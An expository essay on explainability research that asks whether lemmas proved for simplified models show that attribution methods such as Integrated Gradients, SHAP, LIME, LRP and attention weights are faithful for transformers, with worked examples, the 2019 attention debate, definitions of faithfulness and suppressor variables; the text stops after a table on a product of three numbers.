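# Proofs in simplified models as evidence that explanation methods are faithful

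## Explanation methods, transformers and the question of evidence

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and an input and returns an account of why the model gave its output. The account is usually an attribution, which scores each word of a text or pixel of an image for its part in the output. Such methods are of interest because a neural network computes its output from a very large number of learned parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model actually computes. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody has a separate list of what actually determined the output to compare with the scores.

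Researchers sometimes use a proof to support a method for explaining the outputs of a transformer, the type of network used in today's large language models. They prove a lemma about the method for a much simpler model, such as a linear function or a single attention layer, where they can work out the right answer by hand and the method gives that answer. Then they apply the method to a full transformer and call it faithful. Even if the lemma is correct, this leaves open what it tells a reader about the full transformer, for which nobody has proved anything.

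The question matters in practice because people use explanations to audit models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. When they explained one of its predictions, the high-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. Nobody could have detected this problem from the accuracy alone. An auditor using an unfaithful method might have seen sensible religious words instead and approved the classifier.

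### The main families of method

The simplest attributions use the gradient of the output with respect to a feature, which measures how fast the output would change if the feature changed slightly. For f = 3a + 2b at a = 1, b = 4, the gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 for a and 2 × 4 = 8 for b. These scores add up to 11, the value of f. The gradient ranks a first and the product ranks b first, and both rankings are correct because they measure different things. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish how much a change in an input would change the output from how much the input contributed to the current output. In a language model, each word enters as a vector, so gradient times input becomes the dot product of that vector and the gradient with respect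 to it.

Gradients fail where a function goes flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers by zero. As x moves from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the whole rise happens before x reaches 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it alone caused. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′ (a neutral input, such as a black image), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

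IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂x_i ds

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. Integrated Gradients scores always sum to the output minus the baseline output, a property called completeness.

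Other methods remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. The leave-one-out score is the change in output when a single feature is removed. LIME, developed by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many at once. It generates copies of a text with random subsets of the words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this surrogate model, usually for a small fixed number of words, are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed only for fidelity near one input, and they conceded that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly nonlinear even there.

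The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. With n features there are n! orders, so software has to approximate. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea and proved that exactly one solution within a certain class of additive attributions has a set of properties they considered desirable. They had to decide what the model's output is when some features are absent. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), they first used the expected output given the remaining features, and one of their approximations, KernelSHAP, is a weighted linear regression. An alternative is to replace the absent features with reference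 values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two choices agree only when the features are statistically independent, and words in a sentence are not.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward through the network, splitting it among the inputs of each layer. In a linear layer, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution on the forward pass. For example, if f = 3a + 2b with a = 1 and b = 4, the score of 11 splits into 3 for a and 8 for b.

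That is the same split that gradient times input gave. Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score give it too, if the baseline is zero, and so does LIME if removal means setting a feature to zero and the fit carries no penalty. A proof that some new method returns 3 and 8 here would therefore put it in the company of all the others, without showing which of them to believe where they part ways. They part ways early. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), and the arithmetic for two further methods is easy to add:

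| Method, with a baseline of zero | 3a + 2b at a = 1, b = 4 | min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 and 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 and 8 | ½ and ½ |
| Leave-one-out score | 3 and 8 | 1 and 1 |

For the minimum of two numbers, Integrated Gradients credits only x₁, the smaller number. The Shapley value splits the credit, since raising only one of them from zero leaves the minimum at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients and so have a stake in the comparison, call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Explanation methods also disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction stayed below 0.5. They conclude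 that no feature attribution is free of assumptions.

### The parts of a transformer

Proofs about transformers nearly always concern simplified versions that omit some components. A full transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector called an embedding for each one. The attention mechanism by itself ignores word order, so the model adds to each embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position.

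Three learned linear maps then turn each embedding into a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the model compares that position's query q with the key k_t of every token t and converts the results into weights:

α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. This conversion, called the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. A head is one such unit with its own three maps, and a layer runs several heads in parallel.

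Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, study a text classifier that consists of only the components described so far and a final linear map. It lacks a practical transformer's many stacked layers, residual connections, layer normalization and feed-forward layers. Residual connections add the input of each block to its output, so information can also travel around the block. Layer normalization rescales every vector using that vector's own mean and standard deviation. Feed-forward layers come after the attention step and process each position separately through linear maps with a nonlinear function between them.

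Some explanation methods also simplify the network. The standard version of LRP for transformers treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in the normalization step as constants (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*). Attention and normalization then behave like linear layers. A newer variant, AttnLRP, also sends relevance back through the softmax to the queries and keys. So the explanation may describe a partly linear approximation of the transformer, even before a proof introduces its own simplifications.

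The softmax weights also offer an explanation that needs no extra computation. Every token receives one positive number, and the numbers sum to one, so they look like importance scores. If the model has several heads, the weights have to be combined, by an average or a maximum, and if it has several layers, they have to be traced back through all of them, as attention rollout does. Arras and colleagues note that such methods are usually not directly tied to the particular prediction being explained. The weights also have no sign. In one film review that Lopardo and colleagues ran through their sentiment classifier, LIME and gradient times input marked "questionable" as counting against the film, while the attention weights could only mark it as important, and ranked "popular" above it.

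### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often conflate. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. A network that learns from human-written explanations to produce fluent reasons for another model's decisions will give plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

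They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give this judge, because it creates unwarranted confidence in the prediction.

An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights content words and would make better decisions, even though no highlight accurately reports what drove the model. Human ratings don't establish faithfulness either, because a rater who could judge it would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Proofs are appealing partly because they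 don't depend on whether people find an explanation convincing. However, they require a formal definition of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent one in the literature.

### The attention dispute of 2019

That gap became a problem in a debate about attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks rather than transformers. These networks read a text in both directions and then apply one attention step.

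Attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. Their rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 none, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the original weights fell heavily on the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found a second set that fell on "was" and left the prediction at 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. But shifting the weights did change the output for patients whom a model classed as diabetic from their hospital records, where a few telling words decide the case.

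They also replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own before the attention step takes its weighted average. In this model the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts. They suggest this is because a BiLSTM mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each position, so a weight on the position of "waste" is no longer a weight on the word itself. Someone who tested only the simple encoder would have concluded that attention tracks gradients reasonably well, and would have been wrong about the BiLSTM. The finding concerns agreement between two measures, neither of which has been shown to be faithful, but it is a measured example of a property that holds in a simple model and fails in a more complex one.

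In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached a milder conclusion. They found that attention predicts the importance of inputs only noisily and is not a "fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the second test. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for a new set separately for each text. A typical review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so a great many sets of weights give the same output, and finding one proves little about what the trained model does. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that another explanation can exist without making the first one false. They also fixed the attention weights to be uniform and found that performance barely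 changed on two news datasets (on one of them, an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.960 against 0.964). Scrambling attention in a model that does not need it cannot show whether attention is a faithful explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a stricter test, training a whole second network to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Such networks exist, which supports Jain and Wallace, though the weights could not differ by as much as the text-by-text search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used each set of weights to guide a simple word-by-word classifier. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the second network's adversarial weights. The learned weights therefore carry information about which words matter, but this does not show that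 they reflect what the original model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that their results should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention.

The experiments were sound enough for each side to accept much of the other's work, but the two sides still disagreed. Jain and Wallace admitted that gradients are not ground truth and that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that whether attention provides an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Bastings and Filippova thought the question was badly chosen, because a developer who wants to know which words mattered should use a method that follows the whole computation from input to output, and attention weights reflect only one point in it.

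Recent papers still differ on whether to treat attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention scores as explanations of legal predictions, repeating the argument that an explanation need not be the only one. It supports this by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and checking whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models disobey instructions not to mention something, found almost the same attention to the forbidden item when models failed (0.011) as when they succeeded (0.012). It treats attention weights as a sign of where information is routed, not of whether the model uses it.

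Reviewing the dispute five years later, Lopardo and colleagues judged that neither side had given its claims a solid theoretical foundation. To address this, they proved theorems about a one-layer transformer.

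## What a theorem about faithfulness has to define

A proof that an explanation is faithful requires a formal definition of "faithful". Researchers have proposed many, and the same explanation can be faithful under one and unfaithful under another. Proving that an explanation meets one definition does not show that it meets the others, even for the small model used in the proof.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, each present or absent, and its score is 20 when all four are present. Removing only input 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. They apply three published criteria to three attributions. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual drops in score, calculated here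 by removing one input at a time. Sufficiency is the drop when only the two inputs with the highest attributions remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

| Attribution for inputs 1 to 4 | Two highest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
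| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different row does best on each criterion. The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but it does worst on sufficiency because inputs 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1. The model is ordinary in that adding an input never lowers its score, and its inputs interact just as words in a sentence do.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the explanations themselves. A score of 12 could mean that removing the input lowers the output by 12 points, or only that this input ranks above the others, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. They rewrite eight published criteria in one notation and sort them into three groups. In the first, the scores should predict or track changes in the output. In the second, disturbing the high-scoring features should change the output. In the third,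 either the high-scoring features alone should support a high model score, or disturbing the remaining features should leave the output unchanged. All eight criteria compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but they rest on different interpretations of the explanation.

The choice of definition can affect people who are refused credit. Lenders in the United States must tell these applicants the principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilization raise the predicted log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet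 correcting the utilization figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The Shapley values are calculated correctly, but whether the notice is faithful depends on whether a "principal reason" means a large share of the total or the change that would help most.

### The axioms

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, they instead listed properties they thought any attribution should have and called them axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) give precise versions of these axioms in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Below, φ_j(x, f) is the score of feature j when the model f receives the input x, and x′ is the baseline.

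- **Completeness:** for every f and x, the scores φ_j(x, f) sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Sensitivity:** if changing feature j never changes f, whatever the other features are, then φ_j(x, f) = 0 for every x.
- **Linearity:** φ(x, f + λg) = φ(x, f) + λφ(x, g) for all functions f and g and every number λ.
- **Implementation invariance:** if two networks give the same output for every input, they receive the same scores for every input.

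*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) restates the second half of Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity requirement. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must have a non-zero score.

Axioms have an advantage over a lemma about a small model because they quantify over all functions. A proof that a method satisfies them therefore holds for a full transformer as well as for 3a + 2b. Sarpong and Commey value axioms because a theorem about a method stays true on every benchmark. But the axioms don't determine a unique attribution. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy all four axioms, yet they score min(x₁, x₂) differently. Haufe and colleagues call such axioms meaningful sanity checks that don't define a correct explanation.

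The notation φ_j(x, f) implies implementation invariance, because φ depends only on the function f and not on the network that computes it. LRP uses the layers of a particular network, so it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. A theorem about every φ(x, f) therefore does not automatically cover LRP.

Papers also use "complete" for different properties, so a reader who sees a proof that explanations are complete has to check which property it concerns. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) calls an explanation complete if whatever the input contains independently of the explanation is useless for predicting the model's output, a definition that has nothing to do with sums. It calls an explanation valid if someone could recover the output from the explanation alone, and proves that for two-class models a valid explanation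 is also complete. Explanations in the paper can include the model's output, so one that only repeats the predicted label is valid, and hence complete.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Another family of definitions treats an explanation as a set of predictions about experiments on the model. The simplest experiment is to remove one word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, define the score of token i as

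α_i = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x without token i)

where ℓ_y is the logit of the output token y, the raw score that the model assigns to y before converting scores to probabilities. This is the leave-one-out score. A lemma can connect a method to it in several ways. It can show that the method's scores equal the α_i, that they lie within some error of them, or only that they put the tokens in the same order. The last is much weaker, because scores of 100 and 1 put two tokens in the same order as scores of 0.2 and 0.1.

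Fidelity of a surrogate model extends the idea to larger removals. The question is how well the surrogate, with coefficients φ, imitates the model near x. The general form of infidelity, which Shanklin and colleagues take from Yeh and colleagues, is

E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input, φ·I is the drop in output that the surrogate predicts for it, and E is the average over the random changes. LIME's weighted fit uses the same idea but has its own rule for sampling and weighting the changes.

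The distribution of I matters as much as the formula. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, setting either input or both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A linear surrogate predicts a drop of a for removing x₁, b for removing x₂ and a + b for removing both. If only single removals count, the best fit is a = b = 1, which is the leave-one-out score. If all three removals count equally, the best fit is a = b = ⅔, and the surrogate is off by ⅓ for each removal. If the scores must also sum to the total drop of 1, the best fit is a = b = ½, the Shapley value.

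Madsen and colleagues define an attribution as faithful only relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions, which they call agreement and validity. Agreement means that, for every intervention in the family, the logit change predicted by the scores is within ξ of the observed change. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, either by including them or by explicit regularization.

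Suppose a model outputs the minimum of two numbers, and the leave-one-out scores are 1 and 1. If the family contains only single removals, the scores agree perfectly with the model, with ξ = 0. Once the family also includes removing both numbers, agreement fails for any ξ below 1, because the scores add up to a predicted drop of 2 but the model's output drops by only 1.

Validity matters because deleting a word from a sentence can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may then reflect the oddity of the text more than the role of the word. Madsen and colleagues criticize SHAP and other removal methods for this reason when the methods use arbitrary replacement values. Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by filling in masked tokens, so inputs with masked positions resemble its training data. They fault gradients under the other condition, because a gradient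 describes an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word altogether.

This definition is more exact than most, but it makes validity depend on how a model was trained. The same scores could therefore be faithful for one network and unfaithful for another that computes the same function, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind implementation invariance. A proof about a network's weights could establish agreement, but establishing validity would also require evidence about the network's training.

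### Suppressor variables

The definitions so far compare an explanation only with the model, but Haufe and colleagues also compare it with the data. A method has their statistical association property if every feature it gives a non-zero score is statistically dependent on the target. The target is the true quantity the model was trained to predict, not the model's output.

They show what is at stake with a very small example, which they call Example B. The target is Y, and a nuisance X₂ is independent of it. The other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂, a measurement of the target that the nuisance has contaminated. The best linear model is

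f = X₁ + X₂ = (Y − X₂) + X₂ = Y

The model X₁ + X₂ always outputs Y, so its output is independent of X₂, but its gradient is (1, 1), which gives both features equal weight. When Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, X₁ is −2, and gradient times input gives scores of −2 to X₁ and 3 to X₂. When Y = 1 and X₂ = −5, X₁ is 6, and the scores change to 6 and −5 even though the output is still 1.

X₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning that it carries no information about the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The input (0, 3) and the baseline (0, 0) differ only in X₂, and the model outputs 3 and 0 for them, so the second half of sensitivity requires X₂ to have a non-zero score at that input. The statistical association property requires the score to be zero at every input, because X₂ is independent of Y. No method can satisfy both conditions on this model. The model is a fully known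 sum of two numbers, so a more realistic network or a better algorithm would not remove the conflict.

"Changing X₂" can mean two things. Someone can change the second number that enters the model and hold the first fixed, which changes the output by the same amount. Or the nuisance itself can change in the world, in which case X₁ moves by the opposite amount and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues mean the second kind of change when they write that interventions on X₂ would not affect this model's output. The first kind may also create inputs that never occur. If Y is a class label that is always 1 or −1, the two features always sum to 1 or −1, so replacing X₂ by zero in (−2, 3) gives a pair that the data cannot contain. Under the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, this removal would not count as a test unless training had included such pairs.

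Example A has ordinary noise instead of exact cancellation. The target Z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂, where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a similar set-up as a measurement that a distractor has accidentally obscured. Only X₁ contains information about the target. But X₂ helps to predict the noise in X₁, so the best linear model subtracts the predictable part and computes a multiple of

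X₁ − c(s₁/s₂)X₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which Haufe and colleagues use for their plots, and a correlation of, say, 0.8, the coefficient of X₂ is −1.01. The uninformative feature has a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the informative one, and using it cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to about 0.29. As s₂ shrinks, the weight of X₂ relative to that of X₁ grows without limit.

Many standard methods give non-zero scores to suppressors. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP among these methods, based partly on a proof that gradient methods and LRP return the weight vector when the model is linear. An author who proves that a new method recovers the weights of a linear model will present the result as evidence of faithfulness, but Haufe and colleagues would take the same result as evidence that the method fails.

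Their case rests on what people do with explanations. Suppose that a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, so age will have a high score. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may then reject a sound model, and a researcher who does not know this may mistakenly report that the disease depends on age. In hiring, a large score for a protected attribute may mean that the model discriminates, or that it is subtracting the attribute's influence from other features. We cannot tell which from the function alone. For example, if X₁ and X₂ were independent evidence about the target, the best model might again be X₁ + X₂ with gradient (1, 1), but X₂ would then be informative. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods* adds that the methods also fail to separate suppressors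 from confounders, which are variables that influence both the inputs and the target.

On the model-side view, faithfulness was never meant to settle such questions. Shanklin and colleagues define it as a relation between an explanation and the model, with accuracy judged against the model's behaviour. The model in Example B adds X₂. If an engineer disconnects the sensor that supplies it, the output changes from Y to Y − X₂, and an explanation that gave X₂ a score of zero would have misled her. Such an explanation scores poorly on removal tests because removing X₂ always makes the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests, but on the model-side view the tests are working properly.

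Haufe and colleagues grant part of this. They accept that a developer who wants to prune unused features needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve developers, doctors and regulators. An earlier paper in the same line of work, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), had already distinguished a feature's influence on the model's decision from its dependence on the target. It argued that a feature should be called important only if it depends on the target.

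The statistical association property also has weaknesses as a definition of a good explanation. A method that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies it, which is why Haufe and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. It also applies to each feature separately. In a set of reviews where "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are equally common, the presence of "not" and the choice between "good" and "bad" are each independent of whether a review is positive, although together they determine the answer. The property would require a score of zero for both features, which is hard to accept for any purpose. Haufe and colleagues also describe a method called Pattern, which relates a fitted linear model to each feature separately and correctly gives X₂ a score of zero in both of their examples. For the same reason, it violates the second half of sensitivity.

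If faithfulness means reflecting what the model computes, then X₂ should have a non-zero score, and Haufe and colleagues' objection is about what people may infer from faithful explanations. That restriction is still serious, because a proof that a method is faithful in this sense would not let an auditor conclude from a high score that a hiring model discriminates, or from a high score for age that age predicts the disease.

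### What three axioms leave open

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that completeness, sensitivity and linearity together leave an explanation method little freedom when the model is close to linear. These requirements look modest, and several methods meet them.

The argument begins with a function that depends on a single feature. By sensitivity, every other feature gets zero. By completeness, the remaining feature gets the whole difference between the output and the baseline output, so there is nothing left to choose. Now take any function f with continuous second derivatives and expand it around a point x₀. It becomes a constant, plus one linear term for each feature, plus a remainder R that contains all the curvature. By linearity, the scores of f are the sums of the scores of these pieces. The constant contributes nothing, and the linear term for feature j contributes the gradient at x₀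 times x_j − x′_j. Therefore

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R)

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. With x₀ = x and a baseline of zero, the first part is exactly gradient times input. Every method that satisfies the three axioms equals gradient times input plus whatever scores it gives to the remainder.

To bound those scores, Taimeskhanov and Garreau add an assumption of continuity: for each input x there is a constant L such that, if two bounded functions never differ by more than δ, their scores at x differ by at most Lδ. They also restrict each of the d features to values between 0 and 1. Let M be the largest curvature of f on this region, measured by the operator norm of its matrix of second derivatives. Their theorem is that

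‖φ(x, R)‖ ≤ L·d·M / 2

In the proof, the remainder is at most dM/2 because no two points in the region are more than √d apart. By the continuity assumption, a small remainder has small scores. If the function is linear, M is zero, so all methods that satisfy the axioms give identical scores. This is the general reason so many methods agreed on 3a + 2b.

The product f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, illustrates the theorem on a curved function. Gradient times input gives 1 and 1. The Shapley value gives ½ and ½, so its remainder is −½ for each feature, a vector of length 0.71. The curvature M is 1, and L is at most 2√d for the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, so the bound is 2.83, well above the remainder's length. Gradient times input, the method that all the others resemble, violates the completeness axiom here because its scores sum to 2 while the output is 1.

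The bound weakens quickly as the number of features, d, grows. With L = 2√d it becomes d√d·M, which for 1,000 features is about 31,600 times the curvature M. Unless the curvature is extremely small, a bound that large barely limits how far the Shapley value can be from gradient times input.

The continuity assumption also excludes Integrated Gradients, because two functions can be almost equal everywhere and have very different gradients. For example, g = 0.01·sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.01 in size. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the two features are equal, so the gradient is always (100, −100), and Integrated Gradients gives scores of 100 and −100. Raising the frequency fast enough makes the scores arbitrarily large even as the amplitude shrinks. Integrated Gradients satisfies the three axioms, so the decomposition above applies to it, but the bound, which requires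 continuity, does not.

ReLU networks have kinks, where second derivatives do not exist. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose to smooth the network slightly, apply the theorem, and then reduce the smoothing to zero. Under mild conditions, the scores of the smoothed network converge to those of the original. But as the smoothing shrinks, the curvature at the kinks grows without limit, and so does the bound. The bound therefore cannot show that scores for ReLU networks are similar to gradient times input. As evidence for that similarity, they cite earlier theoretical and experimental work that found it for Integrated Gradients and other common methods.

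They conclude from the theorem that completeness and sensitivity are too restrictive. If every method that obeys the axioms behaves much like gradient times input, it may also inherit that method's known faults, such as tending to highlight edges in images regardless of what the model has learned. They also find the axioms hard to adjust. If we drop the baseline and require the scores to sum to f(x), constant functions cause a contradiction. A constant function with the value 5 depends on no feature, so sensitivity makes every score zero, but the scores must sum to 5. Requiring zero scores wherever the function is flat near the input also conflicts with completeness. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere except at the step, so all scores would be zero far beyond the step, but completeness requires them to sum to 1. Impossibility theorems about attribution use the same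 axioms as premises.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and drop the other two axioms. Their framework starts with a choice of how to score functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, then obtains the scores of any continuous function by adding up boxes. With two features, one natural choice that the framework permits is to score x₁ by the average output over all values of x₂, with x₁ held fixed. For f = x₂, this gives x₁ a score of ½, although the function does not depend on x₁. Most people would call that an error in an explanation of what a model computes. Sensitivity may be restrictive, but a definition of faithfulness without it needs another way to rule out such scores. A narrower conclusion is better supported, that the axioms determine almost everything for nearly linear functions but too little to select a method for strongly curved ones.

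### What a definition has to fix

Sarpong and Commey list five choices that determine an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference point, the path between reference and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the quantity that a backward pass conserves. These choices specify a method, but a theorem about the method's faithfulness also needs its own definitions, four of which can change whether the theorem is true.

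The **model class** is the set of functions the theorem covers. Requiring functions to be twice continuously differentiable excludes ReLU networks, and requiring them to be linear excludes nearly all models in use. Authors should also say whether the result concerns the function or a particular network that computes it, since methods such as LRP depend on the network.

The **baseline or intervention** determines what the scores are compared with. In the credit example, the bank's researchers illustrated their method with a reference applicant at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because a refused applicant wants to know what separated the application from an approved one. Both references give correct Shapley values but can give different reasons. For language models, the author has to say whether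 removing a word means deleting, masking or replacing it, and whether several words may be removed at once.

The **input distribution** determines which inputs the claim covers. A bound for every input is stronger than a bound on the average over natural text, because an average can hide large errors on rare inputs, which are often the ones an auditor cares about. If the claim also concerns the target, as the statistical association property does, the definition needs the joint distribution of inputs and target, because the correct scores for the same function can change with the data distribution.

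The **tolerance** is the largest error that still counts as faithful, and it has to be judged against the size of the effects. If removing a word typically changes a logit by 0.5, a guarantee that every score is within 1 of the true change would allow a score of zero for most words. A guarantee about ranks also needs a rule for near-ties, since an error of 0.01 can reverse the order of two words whose true effects differ by 0.005.

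A claim with all four parts might read: for every one-layer attention classifier whose embeddings have length at most 1, and every text of at most 200 tokens, replacing any single token with the mask token changes the logit by an amount within 0.01 of that token's score. Someone could prove or refute this claim, but a proof would not cover masking two tokens at once, a text of 300 tokens, or a classifier with a second layer.

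## What a failure in a simple model proves

A claim about every model in a class is false if it fails for one member, however small. If a method gives a wrong answer on one ReLU network with two inputs, it is not faithful for all ReLU networks. Right answers on that network and a hundred other small ones would not show that the method is faithful for the rest. Proofs about small models are therefore much stronger as refutations than as support.

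A failure in a small model refutes a claim about a class of models only if the small model belongs to that class. Linear functions belong to the class of ReLU networks, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every number x. But an attention layer without a softmax is not a standard transformer, so a method's failure on such a layer does not refute a claim about standard transformers unless someone observes the same failure with the softmax in place or gives a reason to expect it.

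An author who proves a lemma for a linear model and then applies the method to a large network rarely states the claim that connects the two. The claim might be that the method is faithful for every network, or that it is faithful for this network because this network resembles a linear model in some relevant way. A counterexample refutes the general claim, so the author has to defend the narrower one. It does not settle whether the method usually works on trained networks, which depends on how often such failures occur in them.

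### A product of three numbers

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values. Both factors in each product depend on the input, and LRP's proportional rule for linear layers does not determine how to divide relevance between them. AttnLRP gives each factor half the relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests this rule on f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

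A network can compute the product as (x₁x₂)x₃. Working backward, the rule gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the intermediate product x₁x₂, which then splits into 6 and 6. Another network can compute x₁(x₂x₃), and in that case x₁ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. The two networks always give the same output and have the same gradients. Setting any one input to zero makes the output zero, so all three leave-one-out scores are 24. The scores for two further methods, with a baseline of zero, are easy to add:

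| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out score | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 |

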